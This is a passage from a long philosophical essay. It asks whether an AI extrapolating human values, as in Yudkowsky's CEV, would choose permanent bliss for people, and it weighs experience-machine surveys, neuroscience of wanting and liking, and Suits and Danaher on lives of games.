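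The first step also assumes that people know what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked him to explain his choice. Very few of the men noticed. The rest gave reasons, such as liking the woman's smile, even when the woman they had actually picked looked solemn. Ann might be inventing her reasons for refusing an implant in the same way. But nothing in the experiment suggests that her real reasons are about pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude only that human values are complex and partly hidden from the people who hold them.

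The LessWrong essay *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* disputes the second step, arguing that knowledge changes what people want as well as how they pursue it. A hunter-gatherer who wants to kill a lot of animals and become chief might, in other circumstances, have been a vegetarian mathematician. Nobody would watch a film they already knew. By the same reasoning, if Ann knew everything, she would have no curiosity left to satisfy, and so one less reason to choose something other than bliss.

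A commenter replied that the improved Ann would only be advising the present one, and people often recommend films they don't want to see again. This reply answers the example, but it assumes that the improved Ann still sees value in films. If she has come to think that only pleasure matters, her advice will reflect that.

### Knowing what bliss feels like

Learning what bliss feels like could change Ann's mind more than any other knowledge. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. Someone who has only read about the implant isn't vividly informed about it. To meet Railton's standard, Ann would presumably have to know bliss as well as people who have felt it. That seems fair to hedonists, who suspect that people turn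 bliss down because they have never felt it. But the experience might overwhelm Ann's judgment instead of informing it, and then her verdict would be worth little.

Other philosophers have defined the informed person differently, and they disagree over how much Ann has to feel. crazy88 and Muehlhauser quote several. Henry Sidgwick, writing in 1874, required her to foresee the consequences of every option accurately, which she might do from a good forecast. John Rawls wanted her to consider what it would be like to carry out each plan. John Harsanyi required a state of mind "most conducive to rational choice", which would exclude Ann while she was in ecstasy but not when she remembered it afterwards.

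Loeb (1995) identifies two intuitions behind all such theories. One is that a person's good must be connected with what moves her. The other is that what moves her when she is fully informed is an improvement on what moved her before. A taste of bliss makes it hard to satisfy both. Like a first dose of heroin, it would certainly move Ann and add to what she knows, but that doesn't make her new desire an improvement.

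Yudkowsky's treatment of heroin in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* would also apply to bliss. The AI could predict both Ann's bliss and her craving for more of it, but it would judge them by her present values, so the craving itself would not count toward the decision.

A hedonist could object that this excludes the best evidence. If people learn that pleasure is good by feeling it, an AI that discounts whatever Ann would want after feeling it has prejudged whether it is good. Pearce's distinction between wanting and enjoying suggests a compromise in which the AI counts how good the bliss would feel but ignores how badly she would want more. That would be fairer, but her present values would still determine how much the good feeling mattered, and the hedonist distrusts those values.

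Yudkowsky also admits that he still has no good idea how the AI could judge conscious experiences without having any. He compares it to modelling things getting wet without modelling any water. The AI could run a detailed simulation of Ann in bliss, but the simulation might then be a person, created only to be consulted. In the CEV paper he worries that banning conscious simulations could bias the results. Judgments about bliss seem especially prone to this bias because bliss consists only of how it feels, whereas an AI can represent a friendship partly through what the friends do for each other.

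### Nobody can try every life

Suppose the AI could let Ann sample both bliss and ordinary life. Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind this as a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could see what all her possible lives would be like. Rosati doubts that this ideal can tell us what is good for someone. According to Norlin's (1995) review of the paper, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. If Ann had experienced thousands of lives, many of them blissful, she might not care about enough of the same things as the real Ann to speak for her.

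In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel raised four related objections, which crazy88 and Muehlhauser apply to CEV. The first is that Ann's informed self would change over time. After one year of reflection she may disagree with the self who has reflected for ten, and picking one version would be arbitrary.

The next two objections assume that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can spoil a person's judgement of another. Ann might find ordinary life grey after a year of bliss, but if she lived the ordinary life first, she might find the bliss empty. To help her judge both fairly, the AI could wipe her memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life is very different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has changed so much since. Getting all the memories back might also drive her mad.

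Bliss makes the memory problem worse. If the bliss has no content, Ann would remember almost nothing about it except that it was wonderful, whereas she could recall her ordinary life in detail. That could lead her to underrate the bliss. Or her memory of its intensity could outweigh everything else she remembers.

Sobel's last objection is that a perfected self might see an ordinary life the way people see severe brain damage, and conclude that the person living it would be better off dead. An Ann who remembered bliss might take a similar view of the present Ann's good evenings. Yudkowsky suspects that this contempt comes from the tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. Suppose, with invented scores, that an ordinary day is worth 6 and a day of bliss 10. Moving from ordinary life to bliss is then a gain of 4, while moving back is a loss of 4 that feels like 8. Such judgements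 depend on a person's starting point, and experimenters can exploit them to make people's preferences circular. Yudkowsky would have the AI convert them into a consistent assessment of the outcomes themselves, so that the difference is 4 from either starting point.

The conversion removes the exaggeration, but bliss still scores higher unless the scores measure something besides feeling. One commenter answered Sobel more simply, arguing that a perfected self wouldn't advise suicide, since it could advise raising the ordinary person to its own level. That is reassuring if the perfected self is wiser and kinder, but if it is blissful, it would advise getting the implant.

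crazy88 and Muehlhauser think a model inspired by Bostrom avoids the first three objections. The AI simulates many versions of Ann, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote and make trades. No single version has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia. Yudkowsky calls this the best model yet offered. The delegates could even strike a bargain over the implant, with those who want bliss settling for a month of it and those who care about her daughter getting the rest of the year.

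But no delegate can compare all the lives, and the outcome depends heavily on which delegates are chosen. crazy88 and Muehlhauser warn that if most of Ann's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing delegates at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Something similar could happen with bliss. Suppose an implant is always available, Ann has a one-in-a-million chance each day of giving in, and nobody who gives in ever wants to stop. If the AI draws its delegates from a thousand years ahead, about 31% will have implants. If it draws them from two thousand years ahead, about 52% will, giving bliss a majority even though Ann's values haven't changed. The designers could exclude delegates with implants, but those are the only ones who know what permanent bliss is like.

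### When there is nothing left to strive for

Even a perfectly fair judge might find that human wishes are inconsistent. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues this in a blog post, *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014), which LessWrong's reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quoted. He imagines people lying on life support, isolated from one another, with electrodes in their pleasure centres that give them the greatest pleasure their brains allow. He thinks nearly everyone would find this future unacceptable because it leaves them nothing to strive for.

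So people want a different future, F1, in which they do have something to strive for. But if they are striving for something, their lives must lack it. F2 is exactly like F1 except that they now have the missing thing. F2 must be better, or the thing wasn't worth the effort. If F2 still contains something worth striving for, there is an F3 that is better again. Häggström's worry is that the series might quickly lead back to the beds and electrodes:

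electrodes < F1 < F2 < F3 < … < electrodes

People's preferences would then be circular, like those of the person choosing between three pizzas, and a superintelligence could offer no future they would find good enough. Häggström doesn't claim to know how serious the problem is. He says there may be a way around it, but that human values could contain some other contradiction that can't be avoided.

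A commenter replied, in Swedish, that the whole process of pursuing a goal may be what is good. People think about their goals, find some of them rewarding, work out a plan, run into unexpected trouble, get through it, succeed and look back on how they have grown. On this view, F2 isn't always better than F1. If Ann is trying to win back her daughter's trust, an AI that restores it overnight removes the lack but also takes away her chance to win the trust back herself. The commenter concedes that such a complicated idea would be harder to build into an AI without something going wrong. CEV has an advantage here because the programmers wouldn't have to write the idea down.

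The series also need not lead to electrodes. When Ann has proved one theorem, she can start on another, and her life may keep improving without becoming any more like lying in a bed. There might then be no best future, since a better one would always follow, but an AI that settled for a good enough future could stop at any point. Häggström's argument works only if the worthwhile goals run out soon. Bostrom does think the supply of profound truths may be limited, so the goals could run out eventually.

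Pearce's gradients offer another way out, because they leave Ann something to strive for without making her miserable when she lacks it. Häggström touches on this idea in a footnote about why God permits suffering, where he suggests that people might perceive any dip as suffering and be outraged by it, however well off they were. People do get used to comfort and complain about small things. But in Pearce's future they would feel far better during a dip than anyone feels now, so an outside observer might not take the complaint very seriously.

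If the contradiction is real, it would count as muddle in CEV, since people would object both to a life with something missing and to a life with nothing missing. Muehlhauser and Helm hope that extrapolation can resolve such contradictions, because people who notice a conflict in their preferences sometimes change them. But Ann could resolve this one in two ways, and consistency alone doesn't favour either. She could give up the demand that every lack be filled, and go on with a life that is good but incomplete. Or she could give up the wish to strive, and then she would have no objection to the electrodes.

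### The order in which people improve

Whether Ann chooses the implant may depend on the order in which the AI makes the same improvements to her. If it first makes her more like the person she wishes she were, a patient mother with few cravings, and then shows her what bliss is like, she might see the implant as a threat to everything she has become. If she experiences bliss first and the AI then asks what sort of person she wishes she were, she might say someone who feels like that all the time.

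In the CEV paper, Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions of the procedure may lead to different self-consistent endpoints, though they may also all converge on the same one. The AI might survey the possibilities and find that one is obviously best. If several remain, each the best by its own standard, he doesn't much mind which one people get, as long as it is "a Nice Place to Live". That seems too relaxed if one endpoint is a civilization and another is a ward of people kept in constant pleasure by electrodes. He would presumably say that the ward isn't a nice place to live, but it would be the nicest possible place by its own standard.

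He also describes a way to search for a definition that works. The AI extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree. If they never do, it tries a different order of evaluation, and if that fails too, it gives up. Because agreement is the only criterion, the AI would choose the second order if people disagreed about everything under the first and agreed on bliss under the second. Yudkowsky keeps the number of options small to limit this kind of accident, and he would have a Last Judge check that the answer makes sense.

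A reader replying to the LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* suggests working out what people agree on now and extrapolating only afterwards. People's current objections to permanent pleasure would then count before extrapolation could change their values. But the agreed values would still be extrapolated, so they could change too.

Muehlhauser and Helm think extrapolation allows for moral progress and may make human values simpler and more consistent, as people drop the accidental products of culture and evolution. They wonder whether someone who could choose their own preferences would still want ice cream regularly. But this simplification could also lead people to choose permanent bliss, because someone who discards one evolved taste after another may conclude that all of them were ways of feeling good. To prevent this, the procedure would need a test for which tastes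 to keep, and the test couldn't simply reject everything evolution produced, since that would include love for one's children.

They suggest that neuroscience might help. The brain seems to have at least two systems for valuing things. A habit system repeats whatever worked before, and a goal-directed system predicts the results of an action and pursues a goal. People may choose inconsistently because the habit system interferes in ways they would disown if they understood them. If so, an AI could extract their values from the goal-directed system alone. This might filter out a craving like the one that kept Olds's rats at the pedal, but it would not filter out a considered belief that bliss is the best thing in life.

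Muehlhauser and Helm also leave many questions open, including which method of extrapolation to use, whether it would lead to a single final set of values, and how much an imperfect method would distort those values. They consider the "grown up farther together" clause especially vulnerable. Ann's views on bliss, for example, could depend on whether she grew up with monks, hedonists or her own family.

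Whether there is a right method depends on what informed judgement does. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, another LessWrong post, it may track a fact that would hold anyway, as a thermometer tracks the temperature, or it may be what makes something good. If there is an independent fact about whether bliss is best for Ann, two methods that disagree can't both be right, and philosophers could look for the error. If her idealized judgement creates the fact, there is no such error to find, and someone has to choose the method. Ann could choose which of her possible selves to listen to, but in practice the programmers would choose for everybody.

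### When reflection divides people

The choice of method might matter less if every method led people to roughly the same values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), doubts that they would. Yudkowsky thinks a future without boredom or contact with reality would lose almost all its value. But some of Carlsmith's friends are happy with endless repetition of the best experiences, or with life in an experience machine. If they would still be happy with this after reflection, Yudkowsky should regard them much as he regards an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He can avoid this conclusion by predicting that reflection would change their minds, but Carlsmith calls that prediction "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

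Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Scott Alexander to explain how people who agree now could later disagree sharply. In the middle of the San Francisco area's rail network, several lines share a track, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes. Farther out, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, nearly every moral system favours giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, but taken to an extreme, one implies filling the universe with rats on heroin and another implies an eternity of hymns. Classical and negative utilitarians agree about almost everything today, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians would want universal bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content with an empty universe.

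Hedonists might not even agree with each other. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into groups with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, each of which regards the others' hedonium as nearly worthless. He still thinks a great many people would, if they controlled the future, make it far better than one full of paperclips, and that a perfectly optimized universe is a bad standard to judge them by, so he doesn't conclude that everyone should distrust everyone else.

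Better information should resolve some disagreements. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, one man wants to worship Jesus and another Allah, and their wishes may converge to some extent if both learn that neither exists. Ann and her neighbour might likewise agree once they knew whether the pleasure from an implant wears off. But the dispute between hedonists and their critics doesn't seem to be about a fact of that kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* also implies that today's shared support for health and freedom is poor evidence of deeper agreement.

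One of Yudkowsky's arguments for expecting people's wishes to agree may help the hedonists more than he would like. In the Middle East, he writes, each side's hatred cancels the other's, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. A wish for everybody to feel wonderful adds up in the same way. Even a selfish wish for bliss conflicts with nobody else's, since Ann and her neighbour can both have implants but can't both win the same race. People who want honour, victory or a particular person's love will get in each other's way much more often. An AI that favours compatible wishes would therefore tend to favour pleasure. But people with very different ideas of a good life can also agree that they don't want to spend it wired to an electrode.

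If the two sides can't agree, they could still divide the universe, as Pearce and Bostrom suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hedonists put 1 of their 100 points of value on this galaxy and 99 on the rest of the universe, while everyone else puts 90 on this galaxy and 10 on the rest. If they tossed a coin for the whole universe, each side could expect 50 points. If the hedonists instead take the rest of the universe and everyone else keeps this galaxy, the hedonists get 99 points and the others get 90.

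The bargain's appeal depends on what happens if the talks fail. People have a good reason to accept a division if they would otherwise face a coin toss, but much less reason if they could simply say no.

### What a veto could stop

CEV's optional veto rule would deal best with disagreement, if programmers kept it. A large minority that still refused bliss after reflection could stop the AI from imposing it on everyone, even if most people had become hedonists.

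The veto would give some protection against a judge who has experienced bliss and can think of nothing else. No explanation could make Ann feel bliss, so a wish she could acquire only by feeling it should count as distant and carry little weight as a command, while her present objections would keep their full force. But Yudkowsky also suspects that people who routinely modified their own minds would treat a regret they could predict after a modification as a simple matter of fact, like learning which box holds the diamond. If brain implants were common, Ann's predicted delight might count as near, and her veto would be easier to overcome. If everyone's objections disappeared at every distance, there would be no veto.

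The rule would help only partly with Häggström's circle. It could keep people out of the beds, but people would also object to every future in which something was missing, and the AI couldn't tell from a veto which objection to disregard. It might have to stop after emergency aid and leave people with the lives they had, which Yudkowsky would consider a safe failure.

A veto protects least against a badly chosen extrapolation method, because the AI has to extrapolate people before it knows what they would refuse. If the programmers use a method that turns Ann into a hedonist early on, the extrapolated Ann won't object to permanent pleasure. They could run several methods and let a strong objection under any one of them block the plan. That would catch more mistakes, but each extra method would also make the AI more likely to do nothing.

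A strong veto would also weaken the hedonists' position in any bargain. In the example with the galaxies, people who dislike hedonium could block it everywhere without spending any of their 100 points. The hedonists would have nothing to offer in return for lifting the veto, and might get no hedonium even in galaxies that nobody else would ever visit.

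## What experiments show about whether people want only pleasure

A veto can protect people from being reduced to pleasure only if enough of them object. Researchers have asked ordinary people whether they would enter Nozick's experience machine, though nobody can survey people who know everything a superintelligence knows.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students. Sixty-six of them, about 84%, preferred reality, but their reasons often had no bearing on whether people want only pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had disregarded some part of the scenario, as people do when they worry that the machine might break down, although Nozick says it works. Another 9% said it would be depressing to come out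 every two years, as his original version requires, which is a reason a hedonist could also give.

### Starting inside the machine

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along. The McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes his wording, in which the operators apologize for connecting the wrong person. The student can stay and forget the conversation, or go back to real life.

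De Brigard described real life differently to each group of 24. When told they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine, according to Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). When told they were really multimillionaires in Monaco, 50% stayed. In another version, students learned only that real life was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% stayed. Basil Smith (2011) put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71% stayed.

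De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias. Most people refuse to leave reality for the machine, but many also refuse to leave the machine when they imagine they already live in it. This weakens the usual argument against hedonism, but it doesn't help hedonists much, because half the students turned down a multimillionaire's life in Monaco, which should be more pleasant as well as real. They seem to have been attached to the life they knew. The group had only 24 people, though, so the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

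Smith doubts that this attachment is a bias, because people who left the machine would lose their friends and familiar places, which they can reasonably want to keep. De Brigard still thinks psychology explains the refusals. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as a possible cause and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

### Advice for Boris

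De Brigard's version has the opposite fault to Nozick's, since a preference for staying put now favours the machine. Weijers tried to favour neither side. His participants advise a stranger called Boris on whether to live in a machine or in reality. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in each, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Whichever life he picks, he will forget choosing it and believe that it is real. Weijers asks participants to ignore the effects on Boris's family, assume that the machines always work, and say what is best for Boris himself.

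About 55% of 77 students chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's scenario. The margin of error is about 11 points either way, so this is closer to an even split than to a clear majority for pleasure. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides, breaks down the shift of roughly 40 points:

- Removing distractions from the scenario, such as doubts about the machine, accounts for 16 points.
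- Choosing for a stranger accounts for 12.
- Dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality accounts for another 12.

Weijers expects people to be more rational about a stranger's life than about their own. They may also be less demanding on a stranger's behalf. Someone who insists on a real life for herself might think it isn't her place to insist on one for Boris.

Philosophers don't seem to be much better than laypeople at following the rules of the thought experiment. In Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Of those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople showed signs of misimagining the scenario, including one philosopher who objected that his girlfriend would be sad.

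### When reality costs nothing

In the original story, Boris has to give up a lot of pleasure to live in reality. Rowland points out that someone who values both pleasure and reality could still choose the machine for him because they think the extra pleasure matters more. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three of them, just over 90%, chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or still believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

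The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Rowland's study severely flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choice. Only one of the 73 gave an answer suggesting that the choice made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) raise a subtler difficulty with comparisons of this type in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems, but the freebie problem*. In Rowland's version, people can choose reality without giving up any pleasure. A person who was 95% sure that only pleasure matters would still choose reality, in case she was wrong. So the result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but they may not give it much.

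### A pill instead of a tank

Some people may reject Nozick's experience machine because they dislike the idea of floating in a tank. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short version of the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill.

A pill is more familiar than a tank, which probably explains part of the increase. The pill also doesn't change how people perceive the world. Someone who takes it still sees her real friends, so she doesn't have to give up reality for pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that she is choosing between pleasure and having feelings that fit her situation.

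Like the pill, an implant needn't deceive Ann, so the pill is more relevant to wireheading than the machine is. But 53% support for the pill doesn't show that as many people would support permanent bliss. If Ann took the pill and still felt worse after a quarrel, she would have something like Pearce's raised set-point. If nothing could lower her mood, the pill would amount to wireheading, even if she went on seeing her friends.

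### Friends who have already gone

Weijers later asked 140 Americans, recruited online, about a machine that offers a much more enjoyable life, free of illness and disability, with improved copies of the people they like. When they considered what was best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. Acceptance was 68% among another 101 people, who were told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again.

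| Study | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, students | Nozick's machine or reality | 16% |
| Weijers, students | More enjoyable machine life or reality, for Boris | 55% |
| Rowland | Equally happy machine life or reality, for Boris | 10% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or live in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Machine or ordinary life | 29% |
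| Hindriks and Douven | Pill or ordinary life | 53% |
| Weijers, online | Machine or reality | 42% |
| Weijers, online | Machine or reality, with family and friends gone | 68% |

Weijers (2019) concludes in *There's No Place Like Home* that people matter more than reality. The 32% who still refused may have valued reality itself or hoped to make new friends in it.

The increase is a bad sign for an AI that offers everybody a machine and lets them choose. Each person who accepts gives their family and friends one less reason to refuse. If Ann's daughter went in, Ann might follow, and then Ann's neighbour might too, although none of them would have wanted a world in which everyone had gone in.

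In the first of these surveys, people who had felt depressed that week, or who were interested in virtual reality, were more likely to accept. Weijers warns that he checked many traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these links could be due to chance.

### What people count as a good life

Other researchers have run experiments without the experience machine. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues wrote stories about a painter called Richard, varying his happiness, his success and whether he had wanted to be a painter. Participants rated how well his life had gone for him on a scale from 1 to 7. All three factors affected the ratings, happiness especially. The paper also describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron about a cheerful man who doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. People's judgements of his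 life depended mostly on how he felt, though the deception had some effect.

This is close to the position in *Deep Utopia*, where pleasure comes first on a list of several goods. De Brigard and Weijers tested students at English-speaking universities, and the position may be less common elsewhere. Lou, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-cultural Study On the Association Between Societal Conditions and the Idealization of Happiness*, surveyed 11,170 people in 43 countries and found that how much people idealize great happiness varies with their society. Dolan (2025), in *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference*, reports on research suggesting that the drive to maximize happiness is largely confined to rich, industrialized Western populations. Neither study involved an experience machine, but they give some reason to expect that fewer people outside the West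 would choose one.

### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists have found evidence for Pearce's distinction between wanting something and enjoying it. Luke Muehlhauser relies on this work, much of it by Kent Berridge, in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*.

Berridge used facial reactions to measure enjoyment separately from how hard an animal works for something. Rats and human infants both lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and hungry rats lick more at sweetness than full ones do. Mice with raised dopamine levels worked harder for sweet food and were harder to distract, but they showed no more sign of liking it when they got it. Conversely, drugs that block dopamine reduce people's desire for amphetamine without removing the pleasure it gives. People with Parkinson's disease have lost many of their dopamine neurons, yet chocolate milk tastes as good to them as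 to anyone else.

Lip-licking is a reaction to taste, and an observer has to infer the feeling behind it. It may not be a good guide to more complicated pleasures, such as finishing a proof.

The few well-known cases of people with brain electrodes fit the distinction between wanting and liking, although they don't prove it. In 1972 Charles Moan and Robert Heath described a depressed young man, known as B-19, who pressed a button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and pleaded to continue when the researchers took it away. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day and neglected her family. The stimulation aroused her sexually but also made her anxious, and she sometimes begged her relatives to keep the device from her. Berridge has suggested that electrodes like these may produce more craving than pleasure.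 But both patients were ill, and the evidence about how they felt comes mainly from their doctors' reports.

This is a problem for an AI that is supposed to make people happy, even if hedonism is true. If the AI judged its implants by how desperately people wanted to keep them, it could leave people around the world craving their implants without enjoying them, and record this as happiness.

### Muehlhauser's argument in two steps

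Muehlhauser argues against people who claim that all human action aims at pleasure, or that programmers could make an AI safe by telling it to maximize pleasure. He first describes his pleasure machine in deep space and asks whether they would accept it. Most say no, and start to notice that they also want to visit Costa Rica or see the people they love succeed. But they could be wrong about their own motives, so he then cites neuroscientific evidence that the brain handles wanting and liking separately.

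His best example is an experiment with salt. Rats normally dislike very salty water. When researchers deprived rats of salt for the first time in their lives, the rats immediately wanted an intensely salty taste that they had never enjoyed before. Salt-deprived rats do like salt, but these rats had no experience that would lead them to expect that pleasure, which makes it hard for a hedonist to say that they were seeking it.

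This is good evidence that people are motivated by more than pleasure, but much weaker evidence about what is good for them. One commenter replied that wanting a drug without enjoying it may only mean that the brain has been fooled. Smokers who hate cigarettes would probably describe their own craving this way. Another commenter pointed out that a better machine could stimulate wanting along with liking. Its users would then want exactly what they had, and Muehlhauser's evidence would give no reason to think they were badly off.

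### From Boris to Ann

Nearly all the surveys ask about false experience rather than pure pleasure. In Weijers's scenario, Boris is offered a machine whose experiences include striving, grief and apparent friends. A person could gladly recommend that machine and still be appalled by bliss without content. Muehlhauser's question is closer to wireheading, but the "most people" in his essay are people he has argued with, not a survey sample.

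The participants also had no experience of what they were turning down. Smith argues that imagining such a choice is too different from facing it for surveys to be very useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people may judge better when they aren't swayed by the feelings of the moment. That is a fair defence of the surveys as evidence of what people value, but not as predictions of what people would do. One of Muehlhauser's readers, thinking of the pull of *World of Warcraft*, guessed that the streets would be deserted if anyone could easily get an experience machine.

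CEV would start with people like these participants and work out what they would want if they knew more. Someone who refused because she expected the machine to break down might accept once she knew that it wouldn't. Most of Rowland's participants gave a reason that learning more about the machine wouldn't remove, though years of argument might. The surveys also asked what would be best for one person, so someone who sent Boris to the machine could still object to an AI that sent everybody.

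## Are invented challenges any better than pleasure on demand?

Most of Rowland's participants wanted Boris to have a real life. But in a solved world, much of real life would consist of invented challenges. In both Yudkowsky's law of challenge and Bostrom's artificial purpose, people keep striving when they no longer need to, and some readers suspect that this is only a slower way of giving them pleasure.

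One of these readers, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* (2008), imagines that people can copy an insight from one brain to another. The commenter thinks neither copying the insight nor working it out the old way would be fun, because copying would take no effort and, with everyone aware of the shortcut, working it out would be no "true victory".

### Wireheading with an extra step

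Suppose Ann spends six years learning a difficult violin piece, although an AI could have edited the skill into her brain overnight. The objection to her project goes like this:

1. The AI could give Ann the result immediately.
2. She therefore practises only to get a feeling of achievement.
3. Anything a person does only for the feeling it produces is a means to pleasure.
4. The AI could produce the same feeling without the practice.

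If all this is true, Ann's practice is wireheading with an extra step, and a hedonist could reasonably tell her to skip it.

Yudkowsky denies that Ann practises only for the feeling. As with the discovery pill, he wants people to achieve something as well as enjoy it. He would also have the AI hold back from supplying results, so that people's efforts still affected the outcome. Bostrom can reply that an AI couldn't supply some results, such as a wedding speech that Ann's daughter wants her mother to write. For golf, he must instead answer that people can value an activity for its own sake.

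The last step is also weaker than it looks. Being proud of an achievement normally involves believing that you achieved something. To make Ann proud without the practice, the AI would have to either deceive her or make her proud of nothing in particular. If she wants her pride to rest on a real achievement, the AI can't arrange that overnight. The hedonist's reply that false pride would feel just as good assumes that Ann cares only about how she feels.

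In the discussion of *Complex Novelty*, a reader called ShardPhoenix asked how fun differs from wireheading if it has no effect on the outside world. One commenter replied that the universe has no outside, so anyone who always needs something external to affect will eventually run out. Someone else asked what could be more internal than wireheading. Another commenter answered that wireheading is bad because it lacks challenge, novelty, emotion and other people, not because it is internal. That answer correctly describes how the two differ, but it doesn't explain why challenge matters if people want it only for how it feels.

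### The grasshopper's utopia

Thirty years before Yudkowsky's essay, the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a society devoted to invented challenges in *The Grasshopper*, a dialogue first published in 1978. Its hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. Suits (2014) defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), Suits says that adding needless obstacles is irrational except in a game, where it is essential. The New Statesman (2019) says that players accept the rules because they want to meet the challenge, so golfers don't wish they could use their hands.

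Suits separates the goal of having the ball in the hole, which a person could describe without mentioning golf, from the goal of winning, which makes sense only within the game. The objection treats them as one. An AI could put the ball in the hole, but it couldn't make the golfer win, because a ball it put there wouldn't count. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI could supply every result, but it doesn't show that winning is worth anything.

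Suits' definition of a game can't establish this because it is too broad. According to *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019), the philosopher John Tasioulas pointed out that a war fought under humanitarian law would count as a game, since the armies give up efficient methods such as torturing prisoners.

In Suits's utopia, machines that respond to people's thoughts do all the work. Treatments have cured every psychological disturbance, and people know everything there is to know. Games are the only thing left to do, and Suits calls this life "the ideal of existence". Somebody who builds a house there is playing a game, because the machines could have built it.

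The grasshopper fears that most people in his own utopia would find life not worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful. They might persuade themselves that human survival depended on their games, and ban the machines. If they then learned that they had only been playing, they would feel that their lives had been "a mere stage play or empty dream".

This doubt makes the objection stronger. If people can enjoy overcoming an obstacle only by forgetting that it is unnecessary, their happiness depends on a false belief. Yorke compares them to the users of Nozick's experience machine. But the grasshopper is guessing about what most people need, and many amateur athletes enjoy their sport while knowing that nobody depends on their results.

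Suits also insists that games are voluntary, so an activity somebody has to do, for whatever reason, isn't a game. Yet people born into his utopia would have to play or be bored to death. Yorke thinks they would still have a choice, because they could stop using the machines and go back to work. Their obstacles would then be necessary again, as they are for the farmers in Bostrom's villages.

### Danaher's defence of a life of games

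John Danaher, a law lecturer at the National University of Ireland, is probably the best-known recent defender of a life of invented challenges. His book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), which he discussed with the physicist Sean Carroll on Preposterous Universe, is about how people could flourish without work. He makes the case for games in a chapter, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019).

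Danaher begins with a paradox. Automation that freed people from bad jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which give many people a sense of purpose. He once suggested enhancing people so that they could keep up with the machines, but came to think this was uncertain and might draw them back into work. He now recommends leaving most discovery and relief of suffering to the machines and withdrawing into games, family and friendship.

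Danaher extends Suits's definition by requiring a game to be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose and the players know this. A job isn't a game even if its tasks are pointless, because people need the wages. But what happens in a game can still be real and important. Players develop skills, make friends and get frustrated.

Much of his case is that people find deep satisfaction in doing something well, as a master furniture-maker or chess player does. He thinks economic pressure often spoils this, for instance by making a craftsperson sacrifice quality to mass production. He also borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that virtues make sense only within some activity, so that a person can be a courageous warrior or a courageous footballer, but not just courageous. If that is right, people could develop virtues in games as well as anywhere else.

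Critics may still think that a life without discovery or helping others is a lesser one. Danaher replies that there are many kinds of good and that lives that combine them are hard to rank. He also suggests that people may have a duty to step aside when machines do better, as human drivers would if self-driving cars were much safer. But by the same reasoning, a hedonist might say that Ann should give up games if an AI could make her happier than any game does. Danaher can resist this only by holding that playing well matters apart from the happiness it brings.

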